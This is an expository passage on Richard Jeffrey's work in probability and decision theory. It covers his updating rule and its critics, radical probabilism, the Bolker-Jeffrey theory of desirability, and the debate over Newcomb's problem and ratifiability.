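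Critics thought this dependence on order discredited the rule. Joyce replies that the order *should* matter in such cases. If a second sip sets the drinker's probability for ale at 0.9 whatever he thought before, it erases the effect of the first. If the sips had come in the opposite order, he would have ended at 0.55.

Often, though, people want to add new evidence to what they already have. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field showed how to do this by treating an experience as fixing the size of a change rather than its end point. If a hypothesis starts at odds of 1:1, and one experience multiplies the odds by 3 and another by 1/2, the odds end at 3:2 whichever experience comes first. Each multiplier is called a Bayes factor. In Demski's example, multiplying the odds on A and on B by 3/2 leaves both at about 62%, in either order.

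Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980 that updating by factors can count the same evidence twice. The drinker's first sip multiplied his odds on ale by about 23. If he applies the same factor to a second, identical sip, his probability for ale rises from 0.55 to 0.97, although he has learned nothing new. To avoid this, he has to judge that the second sip adds nothing and give it a factor of 1. Factors therefore work best with independent sources, and whether sources are independent is also a matter of judgment.

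Jeffrey came to favour factors for passing information between people, and his last book compares the two methods for medical diagnosis. Suppose a family doctor puts the odds of a disease at 1:9, and a pathologist reports that the tissue sample is six times as probable if the patient has the disease as if not. The doctor's odds become 6:9, a probability of 0.4. If the pathologist had reported her own probability of disease, it would have included her guesses about a patient she had never met. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended the same method under the name "virtual evidence". Demski notes that Pearl's discussion reads like a criticism of Jeffrey, although the two largely agreed.

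### Levi and the source of the numbers

The rule doesn't determine the q_i, so it gives no reason why the sip should make the probability of ale 0.55 and not 0.3. The philosopher Isaac Levi pressed this point in the 1960s, and in 1970 he and Jeffrey debated the wider issue of full and partial belief in a pair of papers. Jeffrey's was "Dracula Meets Wolfman: Acceptance vs. Partial Belief". Levi argued that a person's full beliefs determine which possibilities are still open, and that probabilities are for comparing those possibilities. He held that a person can be certain of something today and still have good reason to give it up later. Jeffrey replied that full belief hardly matters to the theory of knowledge, because people choose by their probabilities and because partial belief suits the ambiguous data they usually get.

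This answers Levi's point about the need for full belief better than his point about the q_i. Conditioning has a similar gap, since it does not determine which propositions a person should become certain of. But someone who conditions on E can tell other people what E is, and they can check it, while the drinker can give them only a number.

Jeffrey responded by treating probability judgment as a skill, which people can have without being able to explain it. We can test a skill by its results. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, her judgments are well calibrated, whether or not she can say where they come from. Van Fraassen's 2007 course page at Princeton University, *PHI 313 Theory of Knowledge S2007*, also connects radical probabilism with expertise that we cannot put into words, and with calibration as an objective standard for opinion.

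There are also constraints on how opinions may change over time. If the drinker thinks his next sip is equally likely to move his probability of ale to 0.9 or to 0.3, that probability should now be 0.6, the average. Otherwise a bookmaker could profit by trading tickets with him before and after the sip. Someone who plans how to respond to an experience should also keep to rigidity. Demski observes that Dutch book arguments for conditioning rely on the bookmaker knowing such a plan, and that often there isn't one. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, starts from consistency over time and, with some added assumptions, derives the ordinary laws of probability.

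### Does anything go?

By 1988 Jeffrey was making the general claim that, in principle, "all knowledge might be merely probable". Ten years later he spoke of "probabilities all the way down to the roots". This view, radical probabilism, owed much to the men he called "the sensuous Ramsey" and "the divine de Finetti". From Ramsey he took the idea that belief should be measured as a basis for action. As early as 1956 he had quoted de Finetti on the difference between choosing an action and accepting a hypothesis, and he shared de Finetti's tolerance of any opinions that obey the laws of probability.

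Many critics think such tolerance means that anything goes. In "Bayesianism with a Human Face" (1983), Jeffrey compared probabilities to clothes. No law forbids wearing chain mail on city buses, but few people do. Likewise, most of us make the judgments we do because we would find it unthinkable not to.

He also showed that the laws of probability can determine specific probabilities from a little information. The number of truths you expect in a list of propositions must equal the sum of their probabilities. Suppose you learn that 30 of the 100 bottles in a crate are ale, and you have no reason to think any bottle is more likely to be ale than another. The probabilities must add up to 30, so each must be 0.3. Two people who began with very different opinions will agree about every bottle if both still regard the bottles as alike.

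That proviso is a judgment too, and the remark about chain mail describes how people behave, not how they should. Jeffrey and Skyrms thought that de Finetti's theorems solve the problem of induction without further assumptions, but Schwarz doubts this. Lyle Zynda's *Radical Probabilism Revisited* defends the subjectivist's right to call some judgments better than others. Zynda also rejects the charge that a decision theory built on such judgments cannot tell anyone what they ought to do. The case for ranking judgments is strongest where outcomes become known and forecasters can compare records. For an unrepeatable event, there may be little to say to a consistent person with strange opinions, and Jeffrey seems to have been content with that.

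### Opinions without exact numbers

In the 1983 paper, Jeffrey also dropped the assumption that people have an exact probability for everything. Someone may give A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8, and have no particular view about both being true. The laws of probability require only that the value for "A and B" lie between 0.1 and 0.3. It cannot exceed 0.3, the probability of A, and if it were below 0.1, the probability of "A or B" would be more than 1.

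Jeffrey represented such a state of mind by the set of all probability functions that fit it, and he called this set a "probasition". A person who learns E conditions every function in the set on E. Jeffrey thought a set was more realistic than a single function, partly because people's preferences are too fragmentary to determine just one. Levi used the same representation but called it "unBayesian", so the two old opponents now disagreed mainly about full belief and whether the representation should be called Bayesian. The statistician I. J. Good had complained that such sets divide the functions that fit from those that don't too sharply. Jeffrey agreed but thought the sets were good enough for his purposes.

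Part of that work concerned a puzzle Clark Glymour had raised about old evidence. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it in 1915. If a known fact E already has probability 1, then P(H|E) equals P(H), so E cannot support the new theory H. Garber suggested that the support came from discovering that the theory *implied* the fact. Jeffrey developed the idea with help from David Lewis and others. In the simplest version, discovering that a hypothesis implies a known fact supports the hypothesis if we had thought it more likely to imply that fact if true than if false. Newton's theory meets this condition for the tides. A theory of acupuncture that turned out to imply the gravitational red shift would not, since it would probably do so only because it was inconsistent and therefore implied everything.

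### The later books and current work

Jeffrey placed the 1956 paper first in *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992), directly after a new introduction on radical probabilism. The essays date from 1956 to 1988, and he added afterthoughts to some of the older ones, according to *Tales of a Radical Bayesian* (1993), a review of the book. Jeffrey wrote in his curriculum vitae that radical probabilism "grew out of" his studies with Carnap and Hempel.

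Jeffrey surveyed the whole subject again in *Subjective Probability*, a book of about 120 pages. It starts with the Mars tickets and moves on to testing scientific theories, learning and collaboration, statistics, and choice, including a new treatment of Newcomb's problem. Its examples include Leverrier's prediction of Neptune. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Fitelson admired the book but questioned its new solution to the problem of old evidence, which uses Jeffrey's own rule. He saw no need for that rule here, and he seems right, because the evidence E is certain and Garber had already supplied a sentence for "H implies E", where H is the hypothesis, on which to condition.

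The rule is now standard. Easwaran's *Bayesianism II* (2011) includes it among the basic claims of Bayesianism, as an alternative to conditioning. Radical probabilism has had fewer followers, though mathematicians still use it. Vovk's *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) proves that if two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either events will discredit at least one of them or their forecasts will converge. It then strengthens this result along the lines of Jeffrey's radical probabilism.

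Demski came to Jeffrey from research on artificial intelligence. He was interested in logical induction, a method by which a program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. After a quick test, such a program might assign a very high probability to a large number being prime, although it has observed nothing new. Radical probabilism allows probabilities to change through longer thinking, which conditioning does not naturally accommodate. Demski imagines an opponent who objects that no engineer would deliberately give a machine uncertain observations, and he admits that without the mathematical cases he could not see much point in the theory himself. He continued this line of work in "Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence" (2025). Jeffrey had reached his view from cases like a voice on a record, without such machines in mind.

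## The Logic of Decision and the dispute over Newcomb's problem

In 1956 Jeffrey had left it to the vet and the physician to weigh the probability that the vaccine was safe against what they had at stake. His first book, *The Logic of Decision*, is his account of how people should combine what they believe with what they want. In his curriculum vitae he called it the product of "my long labor (1960-4)" and of "Bolker's and Gödel's merciful midwifery (1964)".

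Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, from his doctoral dissertation. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he had hoped to prove theorems about the algebra used in quantum mechanics but never came close. The results he proved instead were what Jeffrey needed, and many more philosophers than mathematicians have cited them. Jeffrey dates Gödel's help to 1964, at the end of the work and during Jeffrey's year at the Institute for Advanced Study, but his curriculum vitae doesn't specify what Gödel did.

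### A single field of propositions

The leading theory of rational choice at the time came from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the American statistician Leonard Savage. Savage distinguished acts, states of the world and consequences. For example, rain is a state, getting wet is a consequence, and leaving the umbrella at home is an act. He treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. He assigned probabilities only to states, and utilities primarily to consequences.

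Consequences are hard to distinguish from everything else. Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that how much I want the swim depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and how much I would mind cramp depends on how likely I think I would be to drown.

Jeffrey did without the division. In his theory "I leave the umbrella at home", "it rains" and "I get wet" are all propositions, and each has both a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. An act is a proposition that the person can make true. People also have preferences about propositions they can do nothing about, as Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a draft chapter, notes about sunshine tomorrow. The desirability of an act A is:

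des(A) = Σ P(S|A) × des(A and S), where S runs over possibilities of which exactly one is true.

Using P(S|A) instead of P(S) matters when S is more probable given one act than given another. Suppose a government is deciding whether to arm, and thinks that war is much more likely if it disarms:

| | Value if war | Value if peace | Probability of war | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | −10 |
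| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 0.8 | −30 |

Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace. If the probability of war were the same either way, the government should therefore disarm. But des(arm) is 0.1 × −100 + 0.9 × 0 = −10, while des(disarm) is 0.8 × −50 + 0.2 × 50 = −30, so it should arm.

A follower of Savage can reach the same answer by choosing different states: war comes whatever the government does (probability 0.1), war comes only if the government disarms (0.7), or war doesn't come at all (0.2). Arming is then worth −10 and disarming −30, as before, and disarming is no longer better in every state. This works, but the government has to find states that its own choice doesn't influence, whereas Jeffrey's formula needs only the probability of war given each act.

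Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose that a war fought while armed is equally likely to be nuclear, worth −180, or conventional, worth −20. The average is −100, so des(arm) is still −10 whether or not the government separates the two. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, considers this property essential to any theory of choice. Savage's equation is sure to give correct results only if the consequences settle everything the person cares about, and nobody facing an actual decision has a list of such consequences.

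Preferences between pieces of news can be surprising. Jeffrey gives the example of someone who prefers death to dishonour and means to commit suicide if dishonoured. On Jeffrey's figures, death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, yet this person would rather hear "you will not die" (6.8) than "you will not be dishonoured" (5.5). This is because someone with this plan who is alive tomorrow has almost certainly not been dishonoured either, while someone who escapes dishonour still has an even chance of dying for some other reason.

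### Bolker's theorem and the missing probabilities

We can't observe numbers like these directly in a person, but we can hope to find out which of two propositions the person would rather have true. Bolker's theorem states conditions under which some set of probabilities and desirabilities would produce a given ranking of propositions by preference. In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey compared the theorem's role to that of the theorems underlying systems of measurement, which show when comparisons can be turned into numbers.

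The ranking has to be complete and, in a technical sense, continuous. It also has to satisfy averaging, which means that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" must rank between them. For example, news that you have won either a car or a toaster is better than news of the toaster and worse than news of the car.

The remaining condition, impartiality, concerns how preferences reveal probabilities. Suppose you would welcome a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris equally, and would like staying at home less. If you would rather hear "Rome or home" than "Paris or home", you must think Rome the more probable trip, since its higher probability gives the good outcome more weight. If you are indifferent between them, you must think the trips equally probable. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same result whatever third possibility replaces staying at home. Broome observes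 that the condition makes sense only to someone who already has expected utility in mind, which is awkward for an axiom meant to support expected utility. He thinks one of Savage's postulates has exactly the same problem.

Savage's conditions yield exactly one set of probabilities, but Bolker's usually allow more than one. Suppose that A and not-A each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. We get the same ranking if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the desirabilities are 1 and −1.5. The average is zero in both cases (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0). The desirability of any other proposition changes from x to 1.2x / (1 + 0.2x), which increases with x, so no two propositions change places. If nothing is better than A or worse than not-A, we can give A any probability between 0 and 1 and find desirabilities that preserve the ranking.

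Savage avoids this by asking for more preferences. The person chooses between a prize if A is true and the same prize if A is false, and the choice shows which they think more probable. But his theory needs such comparisons for every combination of states and consequences, including ones the person considers impossible, such as a gamble in which the toss of a coin determines tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey's theory people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome reports that Jeffrey regarded this as its main advantage.

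Jeffrey also welcomed the fact that his theory does not fix a single set of probabilities. According to *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he thought the single set in other theories was spurious, because most people's beliefs and desires are imprecise and incomplete. This view is consistent with his use of sets of probability functions in "Bayesianism with a Human Face", but in his decision theory the probabilities and desirabilities come in pairs that we usually cannot separate.

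However, a person's preferences do determine the probabilities if the desirabilities have no limit in either direction. Hájek uses this in discussing the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite (1 + 1 + 1 + …), so it seems a person should pay any price to play. Jeffrey answered that anybody who offers the game "is a liar", since no bank has that much money, and that printing it would cause inflation. Hájek replies that even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the offer is genuine has infinite value. Giving it no chance at all would be the kind of certainty Jeffrey wanted to do without, and limiting everyone's desirabilities would make everyone's probabilities indeterminate. He concludes that the preference axioms restrict probabilities and desirabilities jointly, so that no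 proposition with a positive probability can have infinite desirability.

Joyce objects to the looseness for a different reason. If preferences are our only evidence of belief, a person with mild desires has fewer definite beliefs than one with strong desires. But a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. Worse, a person can satisfy all of Bolker's conditions while being more confident of X than of Y and also more confident of not-X than of not-Y, which the laws of probability forbid.

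Joyce repairs this by asking people how confident they are as well as what they prefer. In the example above, someone who is equally confident of A and not-A must have the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5. Joyce shows that if a rich enough ranking of confidence obeys the usual axioms and fits the person's preferences, exactly one set of probabilities represents it. He thereby gives up the hope, which goes back to Ramsey, of deriving the laws of probability from rational preference alone. His theorem doesn't refute Jeffrey's point about vague opinions, because someone whose confidence is vague won't have the kind of ranking it requires.

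### Newcomb's problem

The most serious objection to Jeffrey's theory comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and beside it is an opaque box. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday someone predicted your choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they predicted you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

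If we measure desirability in dollars, Jeffrey's formula gives:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

So you should take one box. Most philosophers who developed causal decision theory in the following years, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and Skyrms, thought this was a mistake. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If p is your probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

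The government deciding whether to arm could not reason in this way, because its choice would affect the probability of war. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is only evidence of what somebody did yesterday and cannot affect it. Jeffrey's formula treats the two cases alike.

The objection is more serious because it also applies to realistic cases, such as Broome's economic example. A central government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public is good at predicting what it will do. If people expect no expansion, expanding increases employment and holding back changes nothing. If they expect expansion, expanding causes inflation and holding back causes a depression. Expanding is better in both cases, but it is also a sign that people expected it, so holding back ranks higher under Jeffrey's formula. Broome sides with the economists who say that the government should expand.

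### Ratifiability

Jeffrey agreed that his original rule gave the wrong answer here, but he didn't want to put causes into the theory, since he regarded their absence as one of its main virtues. Instead, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he drew on work by the philosopher Ellery Eells to add a requirement that agents choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. This means choosing only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it.

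Suppose you have decided but not yet reached for the boxes:

| You have decided on | Probability of the million | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Someone who has decided to take one box would do better to take both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to do so has no reason to change their mind. The ratifiability requirement therefore gives the same answer as causal decision theory without using the notion of cause.

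Ratifiability recommends taking both boxes only if, once you know your decision, your act gives no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Critics attacked this assumption. The predictor might be good at foreseeing what people actually do, including their slips. In that case, if you decided on two boxes but took one by accident, you would have a 0.9 probability of finding the million. Whatever you had decided, one box would be worth $900,000 and two boxes $101,000, so only taking one box would be ratifiable. Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb's problem in response to this criticism.

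Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, separated what was right in the idea of ratifiability from what was wrong. He used Savage's formula with states that the agent cannot influence, and called an act ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. He proved that if an act stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the relevant probabilities change smoothly, Savage's formula also favours that act at that moment.

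But the ratifiability test can fail to settle which act to choose. Suppose a "nice demon" rewards you for doing what he predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and you think there is a 0.9 probability that he predicted the first. Both acts are ratifiable. Jeffrey's formula gives them values of 1 and 2, while Savage's gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the two theories still rank the acts differently. With a "mean demon" who punishes you for doing what he predicted, no act is ratifiable, because once you settle on one you would rather do the other.

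The idea was more successful outside the problem Jeffrey designed it for. Many causal decision theorists adopted it. In game theory, no player in a Nash equilibrium would gain by deviating alone, which is much like saying that each player's choice is ratifiable. Skyrms shows that the economist Robert Aumann relied on the same concept in a 1987 argument about rational players, although Aumann did not identify it as a separate concept and was not in contact with the philosophers. In 2006, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin arrived at a similar notion, which they called "personal equilibrium".

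### Are these decisions at all?

Jeffrey's last answer, in *Subjective Probability* (2004), was that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. The draft chapter sets out his reasoning. When people deliberate, the probability that they will do a given act rises towards 1 or falls towards 0. Jeffrey proposed that they see the act as a *cause* of some outcome if the probability of the outcome given the act stays fixed while that probability changes. For example, the government deciding whether to arm can become more likely to arm without changing its mind about how probable war would be if it did.

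His main example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because a gene might dispose people to both. Suppose a smoker believes this and puts the probability that she has the bad version of the gene at 0.3. People with the bad version have a 0.9 probability of smoking and a 0.2 probability of cancer. For people with the good version, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is then 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. On Jeffrey's scale, quitting is better news than continuing by 1.8.

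If she found out which version she had, this advantage would disappear. Her probability of cancer would be 0.2 or 0.01 whether or not she smoked, and continuing would be better by 4.2 or 4.96, since she enjoys it. Because the probability of cancer given smoking would change once she knew her version, she can't regard quitting as a way of preventing cancer. Jeffrey thought that she isn't really choosing. Her genes have already committed her to certain odds of smoking, and she is trying to discover how her mind "is already made up".

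He also argued that the usual descriptions of such problems contain too much information. Suppose we know that the predictor foresaw 90% of one-box choices and 90% of two-box choices, and that 90% of the people for whom there was a million took one box. These figures imply that the probability of your taking one box is exactly 0.5. If you then become more likely to take one box as you make up your mind, at least one of the figures becomes false.

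This is a good reason not to state the problem that way. But the calculation that gave $900,000 and $101,000 used only the predictor's success rate with each kind of choice, so we can leave the other figure out. If those rates stay fixed as you deliberate, Jeffrey's test implies that you see your choice as a cause of the million, which causal decision theorists say you should not do. Joyce rejected Jeffrey's claim in "Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?" (2007) and still thinks that the problems cause trouble for the theory. He seems right about the ordinary sense of "decision", since a person in front of the two boxes has to take one or both. Jeffrey's account is more convincing for the smoker, whose supposed gene works through her inclinations, than for someone who can simply reach for the boxes.

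### What the critics kept

Joyce accepts the causal objection but still thinks causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's formula. As usually stated, the causal theory can give different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, a defect that Jeffrey's formula avoids. Joyce removes it by keeping the formula and changing the probabilities that go into it.

You can suppose that you take one box in two ways. You can treat it as something you have learned, in which case the million is probably there, or you can ask what *would* happen if you took one box, with the past held fixed, in which case the probability of the million doesn't change. Jeffrey's theory uses the first kind of probability in its formula and favors taking one box, while causal decision theory uses the second kind in the same formula and favors taking two. Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from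 some epistemic perspective", and that the two sides disagree only about which perspective to take when evaluating acts. He therefore regards *The Logic of Decision* as a correct account of rational belief and desire, though not of decision.

Broome makes a related distinction between deciding what to do and judging what would be good. Suppose you and your twin each have to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so much alike that you will probably do the same thing. Broome holds that you ought to act nastily if you care only about yourself, since you gain by it whatever your twin does. But it would be *better* for you if you acted nicely, and you would be pleased to learn that you were going to. Jeffrey's theory captures this second judgment, which causal theories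 cannot express.

Broome then applies Jeffrey's theory to ethics. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences all obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then social utility is the sum of individual utilities. This looks like an argument for utilitarianism. One could object that society should respect people's preferences about final outcomes but not about risky prospects, because the latter depend on beliefs that may be mistaken. This objection is not available in Jeffrey's theory, which has no final outcomes because we can always divide a proposition further. Broome proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem within Jeffrey's theory, but only with strong assumptions, including that each person's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

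The more recent essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, published on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, largely leaves Newcomb's problem aside and compares how well Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks suit an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent should be able to have beliefs about its own acts, which Savage's framework excludes because it assigns probabilities only to states. The agent should also not have to rank things it considers impossible, such as an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's framework does better on both counts, and a person who adopts it can still choose by a causal rule. One coauthor thinks the framework also needs an account of how an agent comes to see certain things as under its control.
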